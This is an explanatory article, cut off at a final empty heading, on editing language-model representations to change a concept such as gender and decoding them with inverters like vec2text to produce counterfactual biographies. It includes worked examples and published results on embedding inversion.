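# Turning edited language-model representations back into text to produce counterfactuals

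## What does it mean to turn an edited representation back into text?

A language model represents a text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes with them. Researchers can edit a vector to change one property of the text it represents, such as the gender of the person described, and then decode the edited vector back into words. The result should be a counterfactual, which is the text as it might have read had that one property been different.

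There is little direct evidence on how well this works. It comes mainly from *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2025) and *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), which both study gender in short online biographies. Other research on recovering texts from vectors, steering models, and getting one model to describe another's inner state is only indirectly relevant.

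### Vectors, concepts and edits

An *encoder*, written enc, is a model that maps a text s to a vector h = enc(s), called the text's *representation*. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) defines a text encoder as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a fixed-length vector. Encoders are useful for search because texts with similar meanings should get nearby vectors.

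In some work, "representation" means one vector from inside a model, and in other work it means many such vectors pooled into one. A modern language model computes a vector, called a *hidden state* or activation, for every token at every layer, so a 40-token text in a model with 30 layers produces 1,200 of them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the vector at one token position in layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Avitan and colleagues averaged the word vectors from the last layer of GTR-base, an encoder built for text retrieval, into one vector for the whole biography.

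Pooled embeddings and hidden states call for different decoders. A pooled embedding summarizes a finished text, so it makes sense to try to recover that text from it. A hidden state comes from partway through the model's processing. In a model that reads left to right, it reflects the words so far and whatever the model has computed toward predicting the next one, so it corresponds less naturally to a particular text.

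A *concept* is a property of a text that a person can name and that takes a few values. In the restaurant reviews collected for *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), the concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, each positive, negative or unmentioned. A concept is more than a set of words. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a politician's name is deleted from an article, a classifier can probably still tell from the rest whom the article is about.

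An *intervention* is a function f that changes the concept in h and, ideally, leaves everything else alone. Its output, h′ = f(h), is called a *counterfactual representation*. Avitan and colleagues call this representation surgery. Some interventions erase the concept, while others move the vector toward the representations of texts with the opposite value. Interventions can also be applied to single words. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes pushing a word's hidden state across a plane that separates words inside relative clauses from words outside them.

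The term "counterfactual" comes from the study of causation. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) applies it to edited vectors on the grounds that each represents what the original vector would have been if the grammatical reading extracted from it had been different. Decoding an edited vector into text is one way to test whether it does represent this.

### One biography, start to finish

Write D for the *inverter*, a trained model that maps a vector to a text that could have produced it. The whole procedure is then

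s → h = enc(s) → h′ = f(h) → s′ = D(h′)

and s′ is the attempt at a *string counterfactual*, a text that matches the original except in the concept and what follows from it.

Avitan and colleagues illustrate this with the biography of a Florida lawyer, Barry Wax. The original text, s, has two sentences. The first describes his legal work in Florida on a variety of issues and his place in Super Lawyers, a rating list of attorneys, for 2017–2018. The second reads "He is admitted to practice before the courts in Florida." GTR-base encodes both sentences as a single vector h. An intervention called MiMiC, fitted to make men's biographies resemble women's, then changes h into h′. This is still only a list of numbers, so the inverter turns it into a new text, s′. The new text begins "In 2016, Ms. Wax was selected by her peers" and continues with "She represents clients in a variety of practice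 areas", including labor law, real estate, bankruptcy and family law.

The wanted change is there. "He" has given way to "She", and a "Ms." has appeared before the surname (the original had no title to replace). But the award has moved from 2017–2018 to 2016, which has nothing to do with gender. The sentence about admission to the Florida courts has gone, and a list of practice areas has turned up that the original gives no basis for. All of these are *off-target changes*, and they can have two causes:

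- *Inversion error* comes from imperfect decoding. D would garble some details even if nobody had touched the vector.
- *Intervention error* comes from the edit. If s* is the ideal counterfactual text, then h′ may simply not be the vector enc(s*), and in that case even a perfect inverter would return the wrong text.

To separate the two, researchers also decode the unedited vector. The result, D(h), is the *reconstruction baseline*. If D(h) also put the award in 2016, the edit would not be the cause of the wrong year. The published example does not include D(h) for Wax, but the inverter is probably the cause. Avitan and colleagues report that their inverter often changes numbers and places, and the outputs of the two other edits they applied to this biography also lack the original dates (one has 2018, the other 2016).

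The changes in practice area are harder to explain away. A stronger version of the same edit yields a "Ms. Barry" who practises family law, including spousal care and child custody, which the paper describes as one of the stereotypes that the stronger edit introduces. If an encoder places women's biographies near family law, moving a vector toward women's biographies will probably move it toward family law too. One could call that an intervention error, but also a finding about the encoder.

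The edited vector h′ may also not be the vector of any text. Texts are discrete, so their vectors are isolated points in the space (Saillenfest has to work around this to make the mathematics of editing work), and an edit will almost always produce a vector somewhere between them. D can then at best return a text whose vector is close to h′.

An edit can also be too weak to change the concept in the decoded text. This is called *under-intervention*. In one of Saillenfest's examples, a mathematician's biography is edited from man to woman, and the decoded text reads "He received her BA in Mathematics Education", with a doctorate from the "University of South Carolina, Tri Carolina".

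### The number behind the text

Much of this work aims at measuring something. Take a model m that someone wants to explain, say a classifier that guesses a profession from a biography. The *concept effect* is the average change in the model's output when only the concept in its input changes:

concept effect = mean of [ m(s*) − m(s) ] over the texts s

Abraham and colleagues compute it this way, subtracting the output on the original from the output on the counterfactual and averaging over pairs. One of their toy reviews praises a restaurant's lobster and decor, complains of a rude waiter, and has an overall rating of 4 out of 5 stars. When the lobster is "terrible" and everything else stays the same, the rating is 2. A model whose predictions matched those ratings would show an effect of −2 for this review.

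When the output is a set of probabilities, the difference between two outputs is a vector. In an example from Feder and colleagues, a three-way classifier's output goes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), so the changes are −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. Feder and colleagues add the absolute values to get 0.6, which measures how much the output moved but not the direction. Abraham and colleagues instead keep the signs of the changes.

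Pairs are useful because comparing the model's average output on women's biographies with its average output on men's would also pick up other differences between the two groups, especially profession. Feder and colleagues make the same point with political commentary. A liberal columnist's adjectives depend on which politician the column is about, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives partly measures the effect of the politician.

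The text s* does not exist, since nobody wrote Barry Wax's biography about an otherwise identical woman. Every estimate therefore uses a substitute. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, which gave them 15,089 texts in all. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) specify a causal model of how concepts produce a text, change one concept, hold the random inputs fixed, and have a large language model (LLM) write the counterfactual version. Using such pairs, they found that some LLMs, including GPT-4o, barely respond to demographic concepts. A decoded text s′ is also a substitute, and any off-target changes it contains can affect the difference m(s′) − m(s) and bias the estimate.

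### Why anyone wants the text

If m is a classifier that runs on the vectors of enc, one can compare its outputs on h and h′ without decoding anything. Text is useful in three situations.

The first is when researchers are studying the intervention itself. They use these edits to interpret and control models, often without knowing what an edit changed besides the intended concept. Avitan and colleagues describe decoding as a way to interpret the interpretability method. The Wax biography shows why this is useful, since a reader can see "child custody" in a sentence but not in a vector.

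The second is when m is closed. Outsiders can't replace a hidden state in many commercial models, which only accept and return text, but they can give any of these models counterfactual text. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) stresses this advantage, since a developer can use the same set of counterfactuals to rank several models by, for instance, how much gender affects their outputs.

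Counterfactuals can also serve as training data. A classifier trained on biographies in which most nurses are women may learn to rely on gender, and adding a copy of each biography with the gender switched weakens the association. The copies can sometimes remain vectors. Saillenfest, for example, trained classifiers on 50,000 original vectors and 50,000 edited ones without decoding any of them. But the edited vectors must be turned into text when the classifier uses a different encoder from the one in which the edit took place. Avitan and colleagues had to do this because they edited vectors from GTR-base and trained a profession classifier on top of RoBERTa.

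### Why edit a vector instead of writing the text?

The obvious alternative is to write s* directly. This is harder than writing just any text with the opposite value, because all the other information has to stay the same. At the start of the 2020s, Feder and colleagues knew of two ways to do it and explained why both looked unpromising. People can write the counterfactuals, but that is slow and costly for a large dataset, and some changes, such as rewriting a clinical note in a different style, are hard even for a careful annotator. A generative model can also write them, but the models of the time seldom produced realistic text under such constraints.

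Some concepts are harder to change in a text than others. Deleting the adjectives from a review is largely mechanical, but changing the politician an article is about is harder because the topics, the other people in the story and the tone all depend on who the politician is. Feder and colleagues therefore proposed intervening on the text's representation instead of editing the text itself.

Their own method continues training BERT, an early language encoder, with one added objective that penalizes it for encoding the concept and another that rewards it for keeping correlated concepts. They then compare a classifier's predictions under the original encoder and the retrained one. Unlike the pipeline above, this method doesn't move a vector from one value of the concept to the other or produce new text. Later work shares the premise that a representation is easier to change than a text.

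LLMs have weakened the premise that text is hard to edit directly. Gat and colleagues prompted an LLM to change one concept in a review while holding confounding concepts fixed, and found that the rewrites gave strong estimates of concept effects across five models. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives a detailed prompt that limits edits to the clauses that state the concept and rules out new facts about the people involved. LLMs still make mistakes, so *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses an LLM as a judge to catch unintended changes in rewritten transcripts. In September 2026, Saillenfest still maintained that edits to text are difficult to automate and often read badly. That now seems too pessimistic for a simple attribute in a short text.

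A better argument for editing vectors is that people cannot list everything in a text that signals a concept. Avitan and colleagues argue that texts often convey gender subtly, so changing the pronouns and the name may not be enough, whereas an encoder picks up cues nobody has listed. If a prompt limits an LLM to rewriting the clauses that state the concept, those cues stay in the text by design. And however good the LLM's rewrite is, we cannot learn from it what a particular f did to a particular vector.

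### Three routes from vector to text

*Inversion* trains a model to recover a text from its vector. The best-known system, vec2text by Morris and colleagues, generates a candidate text, encodes it, and revises it to bring its vector closer to the target. *Continued generation* puts an edited hidden state back into the running language model, which then generates text from that point. *Verbalization* trains a language model to take a hidden state as input and express it in words, either as a free description, as in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), or as answers to questions, as in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

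Only inversion is meant to produce a string counterfactual, a second version of s that can be compared with the original line by line. Continued generation produces whatever text the model generates next, and verbalization produces a description of a state. Saillenfest and Avitan et al. both used inversion, with pooled GTR embeddings and vec2text-type inverters.

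## How is a representation edited to carry the opposite concept value?

Most of the edits that researchers have decoded into text are short formulas built from texts labelled for the concept, such as biographies marked as describing a man or a woman. Researchers encode the texts, compute a few statistics for each class of vectors, and use these statistics to build a function f that can edit any new vector from the same encoder. The encoder does not change.

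The source is the concept value a text has now, and the target is the value it should get. The source and target classes have mean vectors μ_s and μ_t and covariance matrices Σ_s and Σ_t. A covariance matrix describes how widely the vectors in a class spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show what each edit does. Suppose the first coordinate measures how feminine the wording of a lawyer's biography is, and the second how far the lawyer's work leans towards family law and away from commercial law. With invented numbers:

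- Men's biographies have mean (−2, −1), with variances 1 and 4.
- Women's biographies have mean (2, 1), with variances 1 and 1.

The two classes are the same size, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. The vector to edit, h = (−1.5, 2), belongs to a man who does more family law than most of the men. His second coordinate is 3 above their mean, or 1.5 standard deviations.

### Adding the difference in means

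The simplest edit moves every source vector by the same amount:

f(h) = h + (μ_t − μ_s)

Here the shift is (4, 2), so h becomes (2.5, 4).

People steered models this way for some time with little theory behind it, until *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) supplied a justification. The paper considers affine functions, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant, that give the edited source class the same mean as the untouched target class. Of these, the plain shift makes the smallest average squared change to the vectors. This guarantee is fairly weak because it covers only the size of the edit, not what else the edit changes. *MidSteer* (2026) similarly criticizes steering methods in general, because most add vectors heuristically and offer few guarantees about side effects.

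The example shows one of those side effects, because the shift moves the men's mean but keeps their spread. The man's original vector was somewhat unusual among men. Women's biographies have a standard deviation of only 1 on the second coordinate, so his edited vector, at 4, is 3 standard deviations above the women's mean. An inverter trained on ordinary biographies will have had few vectors like it in its training data.

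The function should move only vectors in the source class, so it also needs each vector's class. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender from the vector, and it was right 96.8% of the time. When the network misclassifies a woman's biography as a man's, the edit takes a vector that is already on the women's side and moves it further in that direction.

### Erasing the concept

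LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is instead meant to make a concept undetectable by any linear classifier, meaning any classifier that adds up weighted coordinates. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean vector. The proof covers convex losses, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. The intuition is that a linear score averaged over a class equals the score at the class mean, so if the means are equal, the classifier has no average difference to use.

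Sending every vector to zero would satisfy this condition and destroy everything else. LEACE is the affine function that satisfies it with the smallest average squared change:

f(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

In this formula, μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data, or rescales it so that the variance is the same in every direction. P then picks out the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

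For a concept with two values, that part is a single direction, and the formula amounts to sliding h along the line of the mean difference until a linear score for the concept reaches zero. In the example it works out as

f(h) = h − [(5h₁ + h₂)/22] × (4, 2)

For h = (−1.5, 2) the fraction is −5.5/22, or −0.25, so the edit adds a quarter of the mean difference and gives (−0.5, 2.5). The edit maps both class means to (0, 0).

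Erasing a concept therefore does not give a representation the opposite value. The mean difference put the man's wording at 2.5, well inside the women's range, while LEACE leaves it at −0.5, near the midpoint between the classes. LEACE has no target value and applies the same function to men and women. An inverter still has to write a biography from the result, and English biographies are full of pronouns. Without a target value to express, it may rely on any faint cues that remain or switch between pronouns, and mixed pronouns are typical of the texts that Avitan and colleagues decoded after LEACE. Singh and colleagues give another example, in which a language model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text has not been steered towards harmless text and could even produce toxic text more often.

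Erasing a feature can be the first step in flipping its value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* splits a word's hidden state into a part that predicts the grammatical feature and a remainder that doesn't. Keeping only the remainder erases the feature. The method then builds a version of the state with either value, regardless of which one the original had.

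LEACE also leaves behind any information that only a nonlinear classifier could use. In the example, the erased vectors all fall on one line, but the men's are more spread out along it, with a variance of about 3.5 on the second coordinate against 1.0 for the women's. If both classes follow normal distributions, a vector erased to (−0.5, 2.5) is still more than four times as likely to have come from a man. An inverter is a neural network, so it could in principle use this difference. The linear guarantee also has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when the class means are equal, a linear score can still help rank members of one class above those of the other.

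### Matching the spread as well as the mean

MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals", is the second edit that Singh and colleagues derived. It gives the source class both the mean and the covariance of the target class:

f(h) = μ_t + A(h − μ_s)

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

The exponents ½ and −½ stand for a matrix square root and its inverse. Many matrices would turn one covariance into the other, since adding a rotation that leaves the target's spread unchanged gives another such matrix. Of these matrices, A moves the vectors least.

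When the coordinates are uncorrelated, as they are here, A multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's, which is 1 for the first coordinate and ½ for the second. The vector h differs from the men's mean by (0.5, 3). A shrinks that difference to (0.5, 1.5), and adding the women's mean gives (2.5, 2.5). The man did 1.5 standard deviations more family law than the average man, and the edited vector is 1.5 standard deviations above the average woman on the same coordinate. MiMiC therefore preserves his distance from the group mean in standard deviations, while the plain shift preserves the absolute distance.

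If both classes follow normal distributions, their means and covariances describe them completely, so the edited men's vectors have exactly the women's distribution. MiMiC is then the optimal transport map between the two, meaning that it turns one distribution into the other while moving the vectors the smallest average squared distance. Saillenfest therefore lists it as "Linear OT".

Real embeddings are not exactly normal, so differences in the shape of their distributions can remain. Singh and colleagues checked for leftover clustering by counting how many of a biography's nearest neighbours shared its gender label. After MiMiC, about 52% of the nearest 128 did, the rate expected by chance in a dataset where 52% of the biographies describe men. Shifting the mean alone left more clustering.

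The formula inverts Σ_s, which causes a practical difficulty. Representations with hundreds of coordinates hardly vary along some directions, and inverting a variance close to zero magnifies noise. Avitan and colleagues set a regularization term of 10⁻⁵ for MiMiC, presumably to limit this.

### Pushing further, and two formulas to correct

MiMiC+ is Avitan and colleagues' own variant. It applies MiMiC and then pushes the result further along the mean difference:

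f(h) = MiMiC(h) + α(μ_t − μ_s)

They used α = 2 throughout. In the example, this adds (8, 4) to (2.5, 2.5) and gives (10.5, 6.5), far outside both classes. The push may be less extreme in a real embedding space, since the invented classes are small and tidy, but there too the edit is meant to exaggerate the target value. This should make under-intervention rarer, and it should also exaggerate everything else that lies in the same direction.

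The 2025 paper gives a different formula, in which the direction v is the source mean minus the target mean and the edit adds αv. Applied literally, that would move the example to (−5.5, −1.5), with wording more masculine than the average man's. The paper's first version, *What Changed?* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), confirms the sign used above by defining v as the target mean minus the source mean. The decoded texts also support this sign, since MiMiC+ overuses stereotyped markers of the target gender. The two labels seem to have been swapped when the notation was revised, and anyone reimplementing the method should use target minus source.

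LEACE removes at most |C| − 1 dimensions, where |C| is the number of values the concept has, so for a binary concept in D dimensions its projection matrix normally has rank D − 1. Belrose and colleagues confirm this with an experiment on 18 parts of speech, where LEACE lowered the rank of the embedding by 17. An older method, INLP, lowered it by 360 and still had not fully erased the concept. The 2025 paper also describes LEACE as multiplying each vector by a projection matrix of rank |C| − 1, which for gender would be rank 1 instead of D − 1. Such a matrix would flatten every biography onto a single line, leaving one number to encode the person's name, job, employer and education. This too looks like a slip in the write-up and not in the code, because the LEACE version of Barry Wax's biography still has his name, state and award, which one number could hardly have encoded.

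Singh and colleagues' restatement of LEACE also puts the whitening and unwhitening steps in the wrong order if Σ is the covariance matrix, as the text defines it. The function would still make the class means equal, but it would change the vectors more than necessary.

### Into a shared distribution and out again

Saillenfest's MUtE*, short for "maximum utility-preserving erasure", treats erasing and flipping as two stages of one process. It gives each class its own invertible function. The function f_s turns the distribution of source vectors into some shared distribution, and f_t turns the distribution of target vectors into the same one. The erased vector is f_s(h), and the counterfactual representation is

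h′ = f_t⁻¹(f_s(h))

In the example, suppose both classes are normal and the shared distribution is the standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The simplest f_s subtracts the men's mean and divides by the men's standard deviations, which takes h to (0.5, 1.5). Multiplying by the women's standard deviations and adding the women's mean then gives (2.5, 2.5), the same answer as MiMiC. A vector and its counterfactual share one erased vector, and because each function is invertible, the original vector can be recovered from the erased one if its class is known. LEACE cannot be reversed this way because it maps many different vectors onto the same point.

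But infinitely many pairs of functions satisfy this description. A standard normal distribution looks the same after a half turn, so one could rotate (0.5, 1.5) to (−0.5, −1.5) before mapping it to the women's distribution, which gives (1.5, −0.5). This alternative also reproduces the women's distribution perfectly, yet it converts a man with an unusually large amount of family law into a woman with unusually little. Matching the women's distribution therefore does not guarantee the right counterfactual for an individual.

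Saillenfest deals with this by favoring plain shifts. Each round of the algorithm rotates all the vectors in the same way, then transforms each coordinate separately for each class so that it follows a standard normal distribution. The first transformation moves the median of every coordinate to zero in both classes. Since medians and means nearly coincide in typical embeddings, most of the shift from one class to the other is along the mean difference. Later rounds correct finer differences in the shape of the distributions. The text experiments used four rounds. Saillenfest also fitted a linear regression for each direction of the edit, to approximate the whole procedure with a single affine function, and decoded its output too.

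The asterisk marks the version that uses the true class label. MUtE without the asterisk uses a predicted label. In Saillenfest's tests on synthetic data, vectors whose labels were predicted wrongly moved roughly opposite to the intended direction.

### Why other content moves too

All of these edits are based on comparisons between real biographies of men and women, which differ in more than gender. Suppose that in the example a person's gender affects only the wording. Rewriting a man's biography to describe an otherwise identical woman would then add 4 to the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. Women average 2 points higher on the second coordinate because more of the women in this dataset practise family law. The table compares the edits with the ideal result under the assumption that gender affects only the wording.

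| Edit | The man at (−1.5, 2) | The average man, at (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal counterfactual | (2.5, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Mean difference | (2.5, 4) | (2, 1) |
| LEACE | (−0.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) |
| MiMiC | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 1) |
| MiMiC+ with α = 2 | (10.5, 6.5) | (10, 5) |

MiMiC does well on the first man only because his practice already resembled that of many women in the data. It makes the average man as much of a family lawyer as the average woman. Any edit that gives men's vectors the women's mean, including MUtE*, has to do this on average. LEACE moves the average man half as far, and all of these shifts are intervention errors.

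Editing gender in real biographies seems to change associated content too. When Avitan and colleagues used MiMiC to edit men's biographies towards women's, "domestic" and "maternal" became more frequent in the decoded texts, and "enterprise" and "hardware" became rarer, relative to texts decoded without an edit. The effect may be small for a typical biography. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of the same kind of biographies, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, because a single direction holds only a small part of what an embedding records about someone's job.

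Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled test on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They selected tweets so that dialect and sentiment were either unrelated or closely linked, then moved the Standard American English vectors towards African-American English. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the edit lowered a classifier's accuracy at judging sentiment from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive, accuracy fell to 63.5%. The edit reduced accuracy more when the correlation was stronger, though part of that drop may come from the classifier losing dialect as a clue to sentiment, rather than from the vectors losing information about sentiment itself.

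The edits are learned from correlations between texts and gender, while a counterfactual concerns what would change if somebody set the gender. *What Changed?* defines its goal causally, as the distribution of texts under an intervention on the concept, and approximates it by editing the concept's encoding in the vector. The correlational and causal approaches agree if nothing else that shapes the text is correlated with gender, but in web biographies occupation certainly is. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, also distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention on a model determines what texts it would produce in general, while a counterfactual is how one given sentence would have read, so their method holds fixed the random draws that produced the original sentence. The half turn in the MUtE* example is a small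 case of the difference between the two.

The moved content may not be a mistake. If gender affects which branch of law people enter, a counterfactual woman might have become a family lawyer. We can't tell from the vectors whether the change in practice is an effect of gender or an error, because both explanations produce the same two clouds of points. Whoever uses the counterfactual therefore has to decide what to hold fixed. Someone testing whether a hiring classifier treats equally qualified men and women differently, for example, will want to hold occupation fixed.

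If content such as profession is labelled, an edit can hold it fixed. One way is to compute the mean difference separately within each profession, comparing male lawyers with female lawyers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applies its erasure constraint within groups in this way. It also describes SPLINCE, a method that removes linearly decodable information about a concept while preserving how the vectors covary with a chosen task label. Like the BERT that Feder and colleagues retrained, these methods protect only labelled content, but much of the appeal of editing vectors was that nobody would have to list what to protect.

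## How does an inverter such as vec2text recover text from a vector?

Researchers developed most inversion methods to study privacy. Companies often store texts as vectors in databases that another firm hosts, assuming that nobody can read the vectors. Morris and colleagues built vec2text to test that assumption. An attacker wants to recover the exact text behind a stolen vector. Someone who decodes an edited vector needs the same tool, but there may be no original text to recover. The privacy studies are therefore the best evidence on how well the tool works, though nearly all of them decode unedited vectors and so measure only inversion error.

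Vec2text treats inversion as a search. Given a vector h, it looks for the text x whose own vector points most nearly in the same direction:

D(h) ≈ the x that maximizes cos(enc(x), h)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Checking one candidate text takes little compute, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens, far too many to check. Vec2text therefore uses one network to make a first guess and another to improve it.

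### The first guess

Training pairs are easy to get by running the encoder over a large collection of texts and storing each text with its vector. For GTR-base, Morris and colleagues used five million Wikipedia passages, each cut off at 32 tokens. For text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI encoder available only through an online interface, they used passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text for search research, cut off at 32 or 128 tokens. In 2023, OpenAI charged about $35 to encode five million documents of 70 tokens each.

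The first model, usually called the base model, starts out as T5-base, a language model that reads one sequence and writes another. T5 expects a sequence of word vectors, and h is a single vector, so a small added network expands h into 16 vectors of the right size. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to make each true text as probable as possible given its vector:

maximize the average of log p(s | enc(s); θ) over the training texts s

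The encoder stays fixed throughout. Only its outputs matter, which is why the method also works on an encoder whose weights are secret.

The base model alone recovers text poorly. It generates text from left to right in one pass, without checking whether the encoder would map that text to a vector near h.

### Correcting the guess

The second model, the corrector, makes use of exactly that information. It takes four inputs:

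- the target vector, h
- the vector of the current guess, enc(x)
- the difference between them, h − enc(x)
- the words of the current guess

Small networks expand each of the three vectors into 16 positions, so with a 32-token guess the corrector reads 80 positions. It then writes a complete new text.

Morris and colleagues ran the base model over the training texts, encoded its guesses, and trained the corrector, another T5, to produce the true text from the four inputs. Training covers only a single correction, but the corrector also works when given its own output as the next guess. This is probably because the training guesses ranged from very poor to nearly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.924 to the target.

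One of the paper's examples is a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass. The name was right from the start, and the table shows how the other details changed over two corrections.

| | Similarity to target | Born | Birthplace | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| First guess | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
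| First correction | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| Second correction | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

A third correction restored the comma after "August" and brought the similarity to 1.00. The first correction already scored 0.99 with the wrong day and town, so details like these depend on the last hundredth of similarity. If the closest text to an edited vector has a similarity of, say, 0.95, the vector may not determine a birthday or a town.

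The simplest version of the procedure keeps one guess at a time, while beam search keeps several. With a beam width of b, the corrector proposes b new versions of each of the b current texts, the encoder turns all b² candidates into vectors, and the b texts whose vectors are closest to h are kept for the next round. Morris and colleagues used widths of up to 8, which gives 64 candidates per round.

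They ran a set number of rounds, at most 50, and when using beam search accepted a new text only if it was closer to the target than the last one. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, stopped as soon as the similarity no longer improved. For an unedited vector, a similarity of exactly 1 shows that the search has succeeded, because two texts almost never share a vector. An edited vector may not match any text exactly, so a similarity below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the search has failed.

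### What vec2text recovered in 2023

In the paper's best-known result, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from their GTR-base vectors after 50 corrections with beam search. The passages came from the same Wikipedia collection as the training data. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, with BLEU in brackets. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share.

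| Encoder and text length | First guess | 1 correction | 50 corrections | 50 with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0.0 (31.9) | 0.0 (50.7) | 40.6 (85.4) | 92.0 (97.3) |
| ada-002, 32 tokens | 0.0 (26.2) | 5.2 (44.1) | 14.8 (62.3) | 60.9 (83.4) |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6 (17.0) | 1.4 (29.9) | 3.4 (44.4) | 8.0 (55.0) |

The first guess was already much better than the output of an earlier one-step decoder based on GPT-2, which had a BLEU of 1.0 on the GTR passages. But almost all the exact recoveries came from repeated correction, and more than half of those for GTR also needed the beam search.

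Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector that never receives the vector of its own guess, so it could rewrite the text but couldn't measure how far the guess was from the target. After 50 rounds without beam search, it had recovered 4.2% of passages exactly, against 52.0% for the normal corrector in the same comparison. The gain therefore comes mainly from encoding each guess and comparing it with the target, and much less from letting a language model revise the text several times.

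Vec2text recovered longer texts less accurately. At around 81 tokens, it recovered only 8% of passages in full, although it still got most of the individual words. A vector has the same number of coordinates however long the text is, so a longer text has fewer coordinates per word. Accuracy also fell with length on collections the inverter had not trained on. Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, had a BLEU of 95.5, and 128-token news articles had 14.5.

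This is a problem for counterfactuals because, after an edit to a long text, the decoder may express the concept clearly but rewrite much of the surrounding text. Even a two-sentence biography like Barry Wax's is probably longer than 32 tokens.

### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments with the inverters that the original team released. From 1,000 GTR vectors of 32-token passages, they recovered 94.0% of the passages exactly, compared with 92% originally. For the longer ada-002 passages, they recovered 8.1%, compared with 8.0% originally.

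In the third setting, though, exact recovery fell from 60.9% to 4.8%. The original team had trained a separate ada-002 inverter for 32-token passages but never released it, so Seputis and colleagues used the 128-token one. When they varied the length of the texts, they found that each inverter did best at the maximum length it was trained on.

They had no clear explanation for the poor result at 32 tokens. Length alone can't be the reason, because the same 128-token inverter decoded the much shorter Quora questions almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 95.1. The GTR inverter, which was trained on passages cut to 32 tokens, scored only 35.9 on Quora questions. An inverter may learn how its training texts end. The 128-token inverter would have trained on many short passages that ended naturally but few that broke off after 32 tokens, while the GTR inverter would have trained mostly on passages that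 broke off. If so, short texts are easier only for an inverter trained on short texts of the same kind, and anyone decoding biographies should train the inverter on biographies of similar length, cut off in the same way.

Seputis and colleagues could not reproduce some of the 2023 scores on unfamiliar collections. For biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, for example, they got a BLEU score of 8.6 instead of 22.8. They suspect that the original team used different versions of the inverter, and they found that some of the original samples contained as few as 90 texts. The lower scores seem safer to rely on.

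Elaasar and Lopes trained new inverters for three encoders (GTR-base, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed) on MS MARCO passages of up to 128 tokens. The test texts were 60 to 80 characters long, with 800 in each of five categories. The corrector ran for at most five rounds, without beam search. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

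| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Both studies used GTR-base as the encoder, but one recovered 94% of Wikipedia texts exactly and the other recovered 9%. The second study's inverter was trained on a different corpus and on longer passages, and it used a tenth as many rounds and no beam search. A recovery rate therefore depends on the inverter, the search budget and the texts as well as the encoder, so the 92% is not a property of GTR alone.

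The ranking of the encoders is also uncertain. OpenAI's encoder came first in every category, but the base model chosen for it had been trained for about 137,000 steps, compared with 34,000 for GTR's. Elaasar and Lopes ran each training once and warn that the ranking may change with a different attack or another run. Still, both direct studies of gender used GTR, and these results don't suggest that it is unusually easy to invert. A newer encoder might give cleaner counterfactuals, but someone would have to train an inverter for it, which took between 32 and 62 hours per encoder on five GPUs in this study.

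Predictability probably explains part of the difference between kinds of text. Many questions about health follow a template ("What are the symptoms of..."), and a language model can fill in a template from very little information. Elaasar and Lopes did not test this explanation. If it holds, stock phrases in a biography should be decoded more accurately than the details of an unusual career.

### Noise and rounding

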